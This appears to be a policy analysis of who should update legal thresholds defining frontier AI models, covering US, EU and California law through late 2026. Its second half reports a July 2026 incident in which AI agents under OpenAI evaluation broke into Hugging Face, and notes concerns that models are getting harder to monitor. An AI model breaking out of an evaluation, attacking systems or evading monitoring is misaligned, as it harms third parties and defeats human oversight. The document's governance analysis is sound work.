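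*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress had authorized the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. A court hearing the case today would choose whichever reading it thought better, unless it found that Congress had left the definition to the department.

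Congress can avoid most of this risk by giving the agency a clear instruction. If a statute says that the agency "shall define" a frontier model and update the definition regularly, the agency keeps that power under *Loper Bright*. The risk would remain if Congress passed a performance test like the one in the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 without saying who should turn it into a yearly compute figure. A developer could then argue that the agency's figure was too low and ask a judge to decide.

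The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle to changing the metric. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a new power of vast economic and political significance. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had used similar reasoning to block an OSHA rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. OSHA had issued the rule quickly under a power Congress wrote for emergencies, but the Court did not think the power reached that far.

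An agency that lowered a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, under a statute that told it to set the figure, would face fairly little legal risk. But if a new kind of AI needed little compute, and the agency switched to a capability test that brought a large new industry under a licensing regime, a sceptical court might decide that Congress had never clearly approved the change. Congress could reduce this risk by naming the alternatives in advance, for instance by letting the agency use compute, test results or any other measure of specified dangers. However, neither Congress nor the agency can list every measure that future technology will make necessary.

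A broadly worded statute could be challenged under the *nondelegation doctrine*, which bars Congress from handing over its legislative power but lets it delegate rulemaking if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In June 2025 it kept the existing test, which some lawyers had expected it to tighten, and upheld a subsidy fund for telephone and internet services by six votes to three. A statute aimed at models able to help non-experts make biological weapons would almost certainly meet this test, while one that told an agency to regulate "advanced AI" in the public interest would be more vulnerable if the Court later tightened it.

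On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect them from such dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions in the same way. Because the Court regards making binding rules for private parties as executive power, the president could almost certainly dismiss the commissioners of a new AI regulator too.

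The ruling has limits. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protections for governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator could not claim. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect certain specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint. The technical staff who would recommend a threshold may therefore keep some protection, but the commissioners who adopt it would not.

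*Slaughter* could mean that the definition of "frontier model" changes faster when the president wants it to and not at all when the president doesn't. Kornbluh would model an AI agency on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but Congress probably can no longer make such an agency as independent of the president as its designers intended. The ruling also complicates the complaint that delegation puts unelected officials in charge, since an elected president can now dismiss them.

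Congress could still restrain a president through procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from outside the president's party. Either rule would make sudden political reversals harder but would also slow the agency. A commission that needed votes from both parties to lower a threshold could deadlock much as Congress has.

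## What happened when agencies were given power over AI thresholds?

By early December 2026, no agency had changed the threshold in any of the main safety laws for frontier models. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule that kept the main figure, but President Trump revoked the order behind it before the rule was finalized. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a fairly quick procedure but has not done so. California's legislators twice considered letting officials reset the threshold, then kept that power for themselves.

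These cases are too few to settle premise 4, that agencies can revise rules in time. But advocates of delegation have to explain them, because an agency that can update a threshold may still not do so.

| Law | Who could change the threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Commerce Department, by regulation | Proposed rule in September 2024, order revoked in January 2025 |
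| EU AI Act (2024) | European Commission, by delegated act | Still 10^25 FLOP |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, July 2025 version | Attorney General, by regulation, from 2027 | Clause removed in September 2025 |
| California SB 53, as enacted | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

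### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most capable models to report on them to the government. It told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that triggered a report, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". This was the widest power in the table. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, SB 1047 would have let an agency adjust only the compute figures in an otherwise rigid definition, while Biden's order let the department choose the conditions. The department could have replaced training compute with another measure.

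Until the department acted, the order applied a placeholder threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A placeholder limits the harm from a slow agency because developers have a rule to follow from the start, but it also removes much of the pressure on the agency to finish its own rule.

In September 2024, more than ten months after the order, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule that would have made developers report every quarter. The bureau kept the reporting threshold for models at 10^26 FLOP but changed one condition for reporting a computing cluster, raising the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department had therefore begun to use its power, though on a minor point.

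The department then had just over four months before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Even the quickest rule in GAO's 2009 study took about half a year after the proposal, and the department's proposed rule never became final. If the department had finished the rule by then, the new administration would normally have needed another rulemaking to repeal it. Congress could also have made the power last longer by putting it in a statute.

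It is less clear that the missing update did any harm. When Trump revoked the order, no developer was known to have released a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold had not yet gone out of date if it was meant to single out the largest training runs. If it was instead meant to track what models could do, and was right in October 2023, it was too high by then. It was about 4 times too high if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, or about 17 times too high if it falls tenfold.

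### The EU's power to move its threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its nearest equivalent to frontier models. These providers must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with chemical or biological weapons. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

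Under the same article, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. The Commission must therefore keep the threshold current, but it decides when an update is necessary.

Under *Article 97*, Parliament and the Council have three months to object after the Commission adopts a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three months. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object. Parliament and the Council can't rewrite the text, which saves the months that negotiators spend on an ordinary EU law. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's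 *Chapter XI*.

This would be fast enough to keep a compute threshold roughly right. Over a three-month objection period, the threshold would become too high by a factor of 1.3 if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, or 1.8 if it falls tenfold. Over six months, the factor would be 1.7 or 3.2. The Commission would first need time to draft the act and consult national experts, but even a six-month objection period is shorter than the eight months that the Digital Omnibus took.

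The Commission does not seem to have used the procedure for this threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25 FLOP, and no delegated act changing it appears to have followed by early December.

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal Commission note that the news service MLex saw in February 2026. The year's priorities included a review of the compute threshold, but the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models came first. The Commission had moved items including the criteria for systemic risk down the list. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one.

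### Up or down?

An update could raise or lower the threshold. Bertuzzi's article describes a threshold from 2023 that tens of models were about to pass, which is a reason to raise it. But algorithmic improvements, which Article 51 gives as an example of a development that could call for a change, are a reason to lower it.

Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right threshold at the end of 2023. To cover the same abilities three years later, it would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or to 10^22 if it falls tenfold. To keep covering only the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year, it would have to rise to roughly 10^27. The highest of these figures is more than 100,000 times the lowest.

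Anthropic wants American laws to adopt the same 10^25 FLOP threshold as an improvement, even though it looks outdated in the EU.

Because EU legislators did not say what the threshold should track, the Commission would have to decide that before choosing a number. A delegated act may change only the "non-essential" parts of an EU law. A modest correction would probably qualify, but a change that brought in dozens of new companies or exempted most of those now covered would be easier to challenge.

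Legislators also set no deadline in Article 51 for the Commission to act on the compute threshold, though they set deadlines for other tasks. The Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year, according to its FAQ on the law. The Digital Omnibus gives it until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on the overlap between the AI Act and product safety laws, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

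When a law sets a deadline, others can sue to enforce it. An earlier EU law, on the pesticides and disinfectants known as biocides, required the Commission to set criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by delegated act by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty. The Commission still did not adopt the criteria until 2017. A government suing over the compute threshold would have a harder case, because it would first have to show that a change was "necessary".

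### Designating one model at a time

The Commission can also decide whether a single model poses a systemic risk without changing the threshold. A provider whose model meets the test must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate even a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure.

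Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. They include a model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, for instance whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. According to the Commission's answers, a model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive. The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

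This power makes an outdated threshold less serious in the EU than in California, where a model below the compute threshold falls outside the definition of a frontier model. A designation also avoids the three-month objection period. But officials must first notice the model, gather the evidence, and defend their decision against the provider. That may be manageable for one unexpectedly strong model a year, but it would be a poor substitute for a correct threshold if strong models below the threshold became common.

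The Commission doesn't seem to have announced any such designation by early December 2026. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts could hardly have prompted one much sooner. It had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Guidelines and a code of practice

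The Commission moved faster when it did not need a delegated act. In 2025 it had to explain which models count as general-purpose, a much larger group than those with systemic risk. Its working paper for consultation suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the paper with the final guidelines. The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), came out on 18 July.

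By then the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used that much compute and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Within a few months, the Commission had consulted the public on a compute figure and raised it tenfold. It had good reason to hurry, because the duties for these models would start to apply two weeks later. Orrick expects the guidelines to keep changing as the technology does.

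Guidelines are faster partly because they have less legal force. The Commission uses them to explain to companies how it reads the Act, but they don't bind the courts, and neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them. They also can't change the 10^25 figure, which is in the Act itself. The new 10^23 line suggests a practical limit on lowering that figure. If the Commission followed the tenfold estimate down to 10^22, its threshold for systemic risk would be below the guideline threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

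Independent experts delivered the code of practice on 10 July 2025, according to *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a notice about the Commission's text. The code covers transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and safety and security for providers of the most advanced models. Under the safety chapter, those providers are to consider, among other things, how a model might behave when it acts autonomously.

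The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to official technical standards, but the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that only standards give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

A code like this can keep the duties of covered companies fairly current, but it does not update the threshold that determines which companies are covered.

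### The AI Office's 36-person unit

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that break the rules can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit that carries out the evaluations, which is one part of the office, had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and can call on the scientific panel.

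By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, roughly one for each person in the unit. If the forecast of 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, each person will have between three and eight. These ratios are crude, since one company's models share much of their documentation and older models drop out of use, but they show how much the workload depends on the threshold.

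Lack of staff could explain the delay, but only indirectly. Raising the threshold would give the unit fewer models to monitor, so an overstretched office has a reason to do it soon. But the people who understand training compute well enough to draft the change are probably the same ones the Commission needs for enforcement, which was its top priority for 2026. A small office could easily postpone the change for that reason, even though making it would reduce the office's later workload.

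### California keeps the power in the legislature

SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency reset the bill's two compute thresholds from 1 January 2027. These were 10^26 FLOP for a new model and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a modified version of a model the bill already covered. If the agency missed the date, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted. A new Board of Frontier Models within the agency would have overseen the scheme.

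Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message that "Adaptability is critical", although the bill would have let an agency update its thresholds. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though small, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. The agency's power would not have met that objection, because the agency could have changed the compute figure but not what the law measured.

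SB 53 originally went further, according to Bennett (2025), *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*. One clause let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. The new definition could use a model's capabilities or a company's resources instead of compute. The Attorney General would have had to consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and to consider thresholds used elsewhere. The definition was also supposed to be simple, easy for outsiders to verify and, if possible, clear to a developer before training began.

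The clause limited this power by requiring the definition to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or ones well behind the frontier, could cause a catastrophe, the legislature would get a report and a proposal, but only a new statute could bring those developers under the law. The drafters thus settled a question that Article 51 of the EU's Act leaves open. The Attorney General was to track the leading companies, while legislators would decide whether to regulate dangerous abilities wherever they appeared.

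California's voters also elect their Attorney General, so the usual complaint about unelected officials hardly applied.

Business groups objected anyway. In a letter reproduced in Bennett's analysis, they warned against giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who is subject to the law. They overstated the danger, given the limits in the clause. They also made two better points: the Attorney General's office had no particular expertise in AI, and the clause allowed yearly updates without clearly requiring them. They suggested that a legislative committee could review the definition each year, with the legislature keeping all of its authority.

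In their letter, the groups also criticised the bill for adapting too little. They argued that a compute threshold could soon become obsolete, "requiring the law to change yet again", and that the definition should respond to evidence about risk instead of following company size. They therefore wanted the definition to be more adaptable, but wanted the official to have less freedom to change it. A legislature could offer both by revising the law every year, but few legislatures revise laws that often.

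By September, legislators had removed the clause "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025). The Department of Technology must instead advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and yearly after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It may recommend measures other than compute and revenue, but the definitions change only if legislators pass a new law.

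The committee had approved the bill 10 to 0 when it still contained the Attorney General's power, so its members had no great objection to delegation. They dropped the power as part of a larger bargain. The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

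A narrower power survived. The state's Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations that let companies comply with the state law by following federal rules, provided those rules are at least as strict. Companies have little reason to oppose this power, since it can only spare them duplicate work.

Another change in that round made the compute figure matter more, even as legislators removed the clause that allowed it to be changed quickly. In the July version, a company that had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP also had duties for its smaller general-purpose models, unless it explained why they posed no serious risk. In the September version, the safety framework has to cover only models above 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below that threshold.

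The Attorney General's power would not have helped before January 2027, the earliest a new definition could have taken effect. If legislators act on the Department of Technology's first recommendations as quickly as they passed SB 53, a new definition could become law in the autumn of 2027, months after the Attorney General's could have taken effect. By then the 10^26 figure would have been in California law for two years, and on Ho's best guess it would be about 100 times too high to cover models with the same abilities.

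### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gave officials even less power when the legislature first passed it in 2025. Both California committee analyses note that it had no way to update its definitions, either by regulation or through yearly recommendations. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that both laws, like California's, rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It argues that this is the right way to begin when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

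California's version can stay current without an agency because large developers write their own safety frameworks, including the level of dangerous capability at which they will take further precautions. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty.

A developer can therefore revise these thresholds within weeks, faster than any procedure open to the Commission or the Commerce Department. But it can also loosen them, and the law gives no official the power to approve or reject the change. Legislators would not let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer, yet they let these companies decide which abilities count as dangerous. The duties apply only to companies that meet the statutory definition of a large developer, so a fixed compute figure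 still determines who has to write a framework.

### Why has nobody moved a threshold?

Slow procedure explains part of the American case but not the EU's inaction. The Commerce Department worked at about the usual speed for a federal agency, which was too slow to finish before a change of president. The European Commission has had its power over thresholds since August 2024, and it could have gone through the longest possible objection period four times by December 2026.

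The Commission may simply have been cautious. It could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and changing who was covered shortly before then would have disrupted companies that had planned around 10^25. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. The Commission's research arm has also published six studies on how to categorise general-purpose models and evaluate their capabilities and risks, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. The studies are consistent with the Commission wanting to know more before it acts, but also with it wanting to avoid a difficult choice.

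A defender of the Commission could add that the EU has not yet needed a new threshold. The current one, 10^25, is low enough to cover most of the models that worry people, and the Commission can designate models below it as exceptions. When the threshold covers a model that is no longer remarkable, the main burden is paperwork for the provider, which can ask for an exemption. This defence works better in the EU than it would in California, where the threshold is ten times higher and errors are more likely to leave out strong models. It will weaken in the EU as the number of covered models grows and the same small unit has to watch all of them.

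In California, the obstacle was political. Legislators never gave an agency power over the threshold, so the problem was not agency delay, caution or understaffing. Companies covered by a threshold have good reason to oppose giving an official the power to change it, and they can do so most effectively while the bill is still being negotiated.

Advocates of delegation can fairly reply that the record is very short. The American power lasted less than 15 months, and serious enforcement in the EU began only in August 2026. But their case depends on agencies updating thresholds routinely, before something goes wrong. The Commission came closest to that with its guidelines, when it had a fixed deadline and a specific question to answer, and Article 51 provides neither of these.

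## How quickly did governments respond to the AI break-in of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the failures behind the breach (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*).

By 5 December, no legislature appears to have passed a law in response, and no agency appears to have adopted a binding rule. Governments took many other steps in those four months, but most placed no duty on any AI company. The two bodies that put legal pressure on developers, the European Commission and California's Attorney General, used powers they already had.

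### A timeline to early December

The table counts days from 31 July, so the true intervals may be up to 30 days longer, depending on when in July the break-in began. "By" means the step may have happened somewhat earlier.

| Date | Days | Who acted | Step | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | 2 | European Commission | Gained power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI | Providers of those models |
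| September | 32 to 61 | White House and AI companies | Reached an accord | Nobody, legally |
| 18 September | 49 | Governor Newsom | Ordered a set of recommendations | State agencies |
| 7 October | 68 | Senator Maria Cantwell | Published a framework | Nobody |
| 16 November | 108 | California's Attorney General | Sued OpenAI | Nobody, unless the state wins or the company settles |
| 18 November | 110 | California state agencies | Published their recommendations | Nobody |
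| By 24 November | 116 | European Commission | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | Nobody yet, but with enforcement powers in reserve |
| By 30 November | 122 | Members of Congress | Put forward several bills and frameworks | Nobody |
| 1 December | 123 | Governor Newsom | Announced a second order | Nobody yet |

### Brussels asks questions

EU legislators had chosen the first date in the table two years before the break-in, so the date was not a response to it. If the break-in had happened in the autumn of 2025, the Commission could have cited the rules but could not have enforced them for most of a year.

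By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news service Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a concern that goes well beyond the break-in because many safety measures depend on people being able to see what a model is doing.

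Almost four months is a long time for a body that had been able to demand documents since 2 August. But the Commission was asking for *additional* information, so it had probably been in touch with the companies already. Most people would also want an enforcer to establish the facts before penalising anyone. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something that happened before its fining power began.

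In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission's questions lead to evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on compute use. The Commission's evaluation unit, which had 36 people in July, can't yet do much of this checking.

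### California orders a report and sues

California's SB 53 already required developers of frontier models to report a serious incident to the state within 15 days, or to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat was imminent, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI made such a report, because the bill text published by the California Legislature exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

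The break-in may not have counted as a reportable incident under SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed only ten months earlier. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom asked, in an order of 18 September, how to expand the list of reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that a rule relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone would not have covered the break-in. If these gaps are real, the break-in is a good example of premise 2, that fixed rules soon misfire.

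The order gave two agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. It directed them to consider outside evaluators, independent checks on companies' safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" to shut down models in an emergency. They published an 85-page report on 18 November, 61 days after the order. US federal agencies take far longer to make a rule, but a report doesn't have to go through notice and comment, and nobody can ask a court to strike it down.

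The agencies also had old material to work with, because the kill switch had been part of SB 1047. Almost two years passed between Newsom's veto of that bill and his order, but procedure took up none of that time. Newsom had disagreed with the bill and came to accept parts of it after the hackings and growing public alarm.

Newsom's order also told agencies to speed up SB 813, a new law on independent bodies that assess AI models. The California Assembly had already prepared an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 1 July, before the public knew of any break-in. A legislature can seem to respond quickly to a crisis, as it might here, when it was already considering a suitable bill.

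On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit is probably the most forceful step in the table, because it could end in a judgment that OpenAI must obey.

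Bonta didn't need a compute threshold or a new statute to sue. If the case depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen, it will also test the argument that general duties can work for new technology. A prosecutor or regulator can invoke such duties at once, but a judge may take years to decide what OpenAI's duty was.

### Washington makes an accord and drafts bills

On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described Congress's window for acting before the November midterms as "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying.

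The White House moved sooner, by asking AI companies for promises. Kornbluh describes the resulting September accord as "morally binding". It is an example of the soft law that Gary Marchant recommends for AI. Soft law is usually quick, because a president can ask for promises without anyone's vote. It is also usually weak, because a company that breaks such a promise doesn't break the law, though it may lose some goodwill in Washington.

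Important parts of the administration's approach were secret, so it is hard to say whether it changed what companies did. On 6 October Democrats were still pressing the White House over an AI framework that it had not released (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Kornbluh writes that the federal AI testing centre's new regime is secret and voluntary, and that the centre has a budget of about $10 million a year. The Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. That comparison is a bit unfair, since there are far more drugs than frontier models, but $10 million would not pay for much independent testing of companies that spend billions on research.

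Kornbluh also describes President Trump's threat, at the end of November, to have the Securities and Exchange Commission make "Super Intelligence" the technology's mandatory name. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* gave presidents more control over such commissions, but Trump was not interested in using them to restrain AI developers. The pacing argument doesn't address an agency that could move quickly but whose political superiors don't want it to.

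On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation and executive action, intended to address catastrophic risks (Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' press release, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). They include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Cantwell wants the federal government to have a role in the testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

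Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework would help only if it replaced state rules, because a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing. Companies have reason to want one set of rules. But in the autumn of 2026 California was taking legal action while Congress was not, so a federal law that overrode the states could have removed one of the few responses with any force. Whether replacing state rules is worthwhile depends on whether someone is able and willing to enforce the federal law.

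Kornbluh lists several more plans that members of Congress had put forward by the end of November. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want a law requiring the biggest AI companies to always be able to turn off their strongest models. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release, and also before companies use them widely in-house. The in-house check matters because the July break-in happened during an evaluation, so a rule that began only at release would have come too late.

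None of these proposals had become law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. The proposals may therefore have a better chance in January. President Trump could still veto a bill, and he has called demands for a slowdown in AI a "conspiracy".

### Would an agency have been faster?

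The Commission could question two companies, and Bonta could sue one, without waiting for legislators to pass a new law, because both already had the power to act. Advocates of delegation can fairly cite this as a reason to create powers before a crisis.

The episode is much weaker evidence that agencies are faster than legislatures at the same job, because they were doing different jobs. In any institution, sending questions takes less time than writing a statute. A proper comparison would need an elected body and an unelected one that both had the power to take the same action, such as lowering a threshold or ordering a company to stop using a model. In the United States, no federal agency had a clear power to write safety rules for frontier developers, so nobody knows how quickly an agency would have used such a power.

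The Commission had rulemaking power over the EU's threshold, but it doesn't seem to have used it after the break-in. It may not have needed to, if the threshold already covered the models involved. Still, the episode gives no example of an agency rewriting a rule quickly.

The officials who responded fastest were not mostly unelected. They included California's governor and Attorney General, both of whom are elected. Their role supports giving somebody standing powers, but not specifically an agency whose leaders voters can't remove.

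The break-in also came at a bad time for legislatures. The midterm campaign left Congress little time, and California's legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December. Both legislatures might have acted faster if the break-in had happened in January or had done more obvious damage. Congress passed the bank rescue of 2008 in 13 days, so the four months without an AI law reflect how legislators ranked the danger as much as how fast they could have acted.

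Some responses also came sooner than others partly because they demanded less. Newsom's order and the White House accord put no enforceable duty on developers. The lawsuit, which could cost OpenAI a great deal, took more than twice as long as Newsom's order. Some of the extra time may have gone to gathering evidence for a serious legal claim, and an agency preparing a binding order against a wealthy company would have needed to do the same work.

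### The powers California's report would create

The recommendations in the November report would give the state much more authority than it had in July. They came from the two agencies and a panel of four outside experts, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main ones.

Large developers currently write their own safety frameworks under SB 53. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing of models by state-licensed auditors during training, development and use. Officials might also assign auditors to companies, since an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

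CalMatters explains in Lost Coast Outpost that California's standards would refer to national and international ones. That would save a lot of drafting, but the state could be left waiting for outside committees, as the EU was with its high-risk rules.

The report also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters describes this as a power for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Speed is a better argument for delegating this power than for delegating thresholds. Legislators can't vote on each emergency, and an official who orders one company to switch off one model isn't writing a rule for the whole industry.

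But officials can't stop an attack they don't know about, and when agents escape from a company's own evaluation, the state will usually have to learn about it from the company or the victim. The report therefore proposes cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. It would also require developers to show that they can shut down their models. An attack by software may well be over within 48 hours, so the shutdown power would be more useful against a second attack than against the first. In July, that power would have made a difference only if OpenAI had refused to act.

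The broadest new power covers *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The report proposes letting the state cap both the development and the use of such systems. Officials would have to decide how much recursive self-improvement to allow and what counts as it, which is difficult when developers already use AI for much of their research. The proposal would also require companies to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. A cap could be based on that figure, but the cap would probably go out of date, as other compute thresholds do.

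Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose that Congress ban recursive self-improvement outright. Officials or judges would still have to decide where ordinary coding help ends and self-improvement begins, but elected legislators would have made the main decision. Under the Californian recommendation, officials could decide whether to have a limit, how strict to make it and when to lift it. That gives them much more power than permission to update a number would, and the need for speed doesn't obviously justify all of it. A legislature could ban the most dangerous form and leave officials to define the details.

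These are still only recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has called the report "a starting point" and promised to move quickly on standards and shutdown authority, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), another CalMatters story. State senator Jerry McNerney has proposed legislation on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom would like a special session, in which new laws can take effect sooner, but Becerra will probably decide whether to call one.

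On 1 December Newsom said he would issue a second order the following week, so that agencies could start their administrative work before the bills pass. He does not appear to have issued it by 5 December. The order would address the delay between passing a law and being ready to enforce it, but officials would be preparing to use powers that the legislature has not granted, under a governor who is about to leave. Asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, Newsom said he was doing his job and there was "no time to waste".

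### Senator Kelly's six months

Kornbluh writes that Senator Mark Kelly's plan would delegate the setting of AI hazard levels and matching safeguards to the federal standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Department of Energy already sorts nuclear hazards this way, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories.

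Hazard levels should stay useful longer than a compute threshold, because they describe the danger directly. Spreading the work across so many agencies would bring in people who understand weapons as well as software. The agencies would also have to agree with one another within the six months the plan gives them to publish the standards.

If the new Congress passed the framework on its first day, 3 January 2027, the standards would be due on 3 July, about a year after the break-in. If the law passed on a more realistic date, the standards would be due in 2028 or later. Agencies run by people the president can dismiss could also meet the deadline with standards too weak to change anything.

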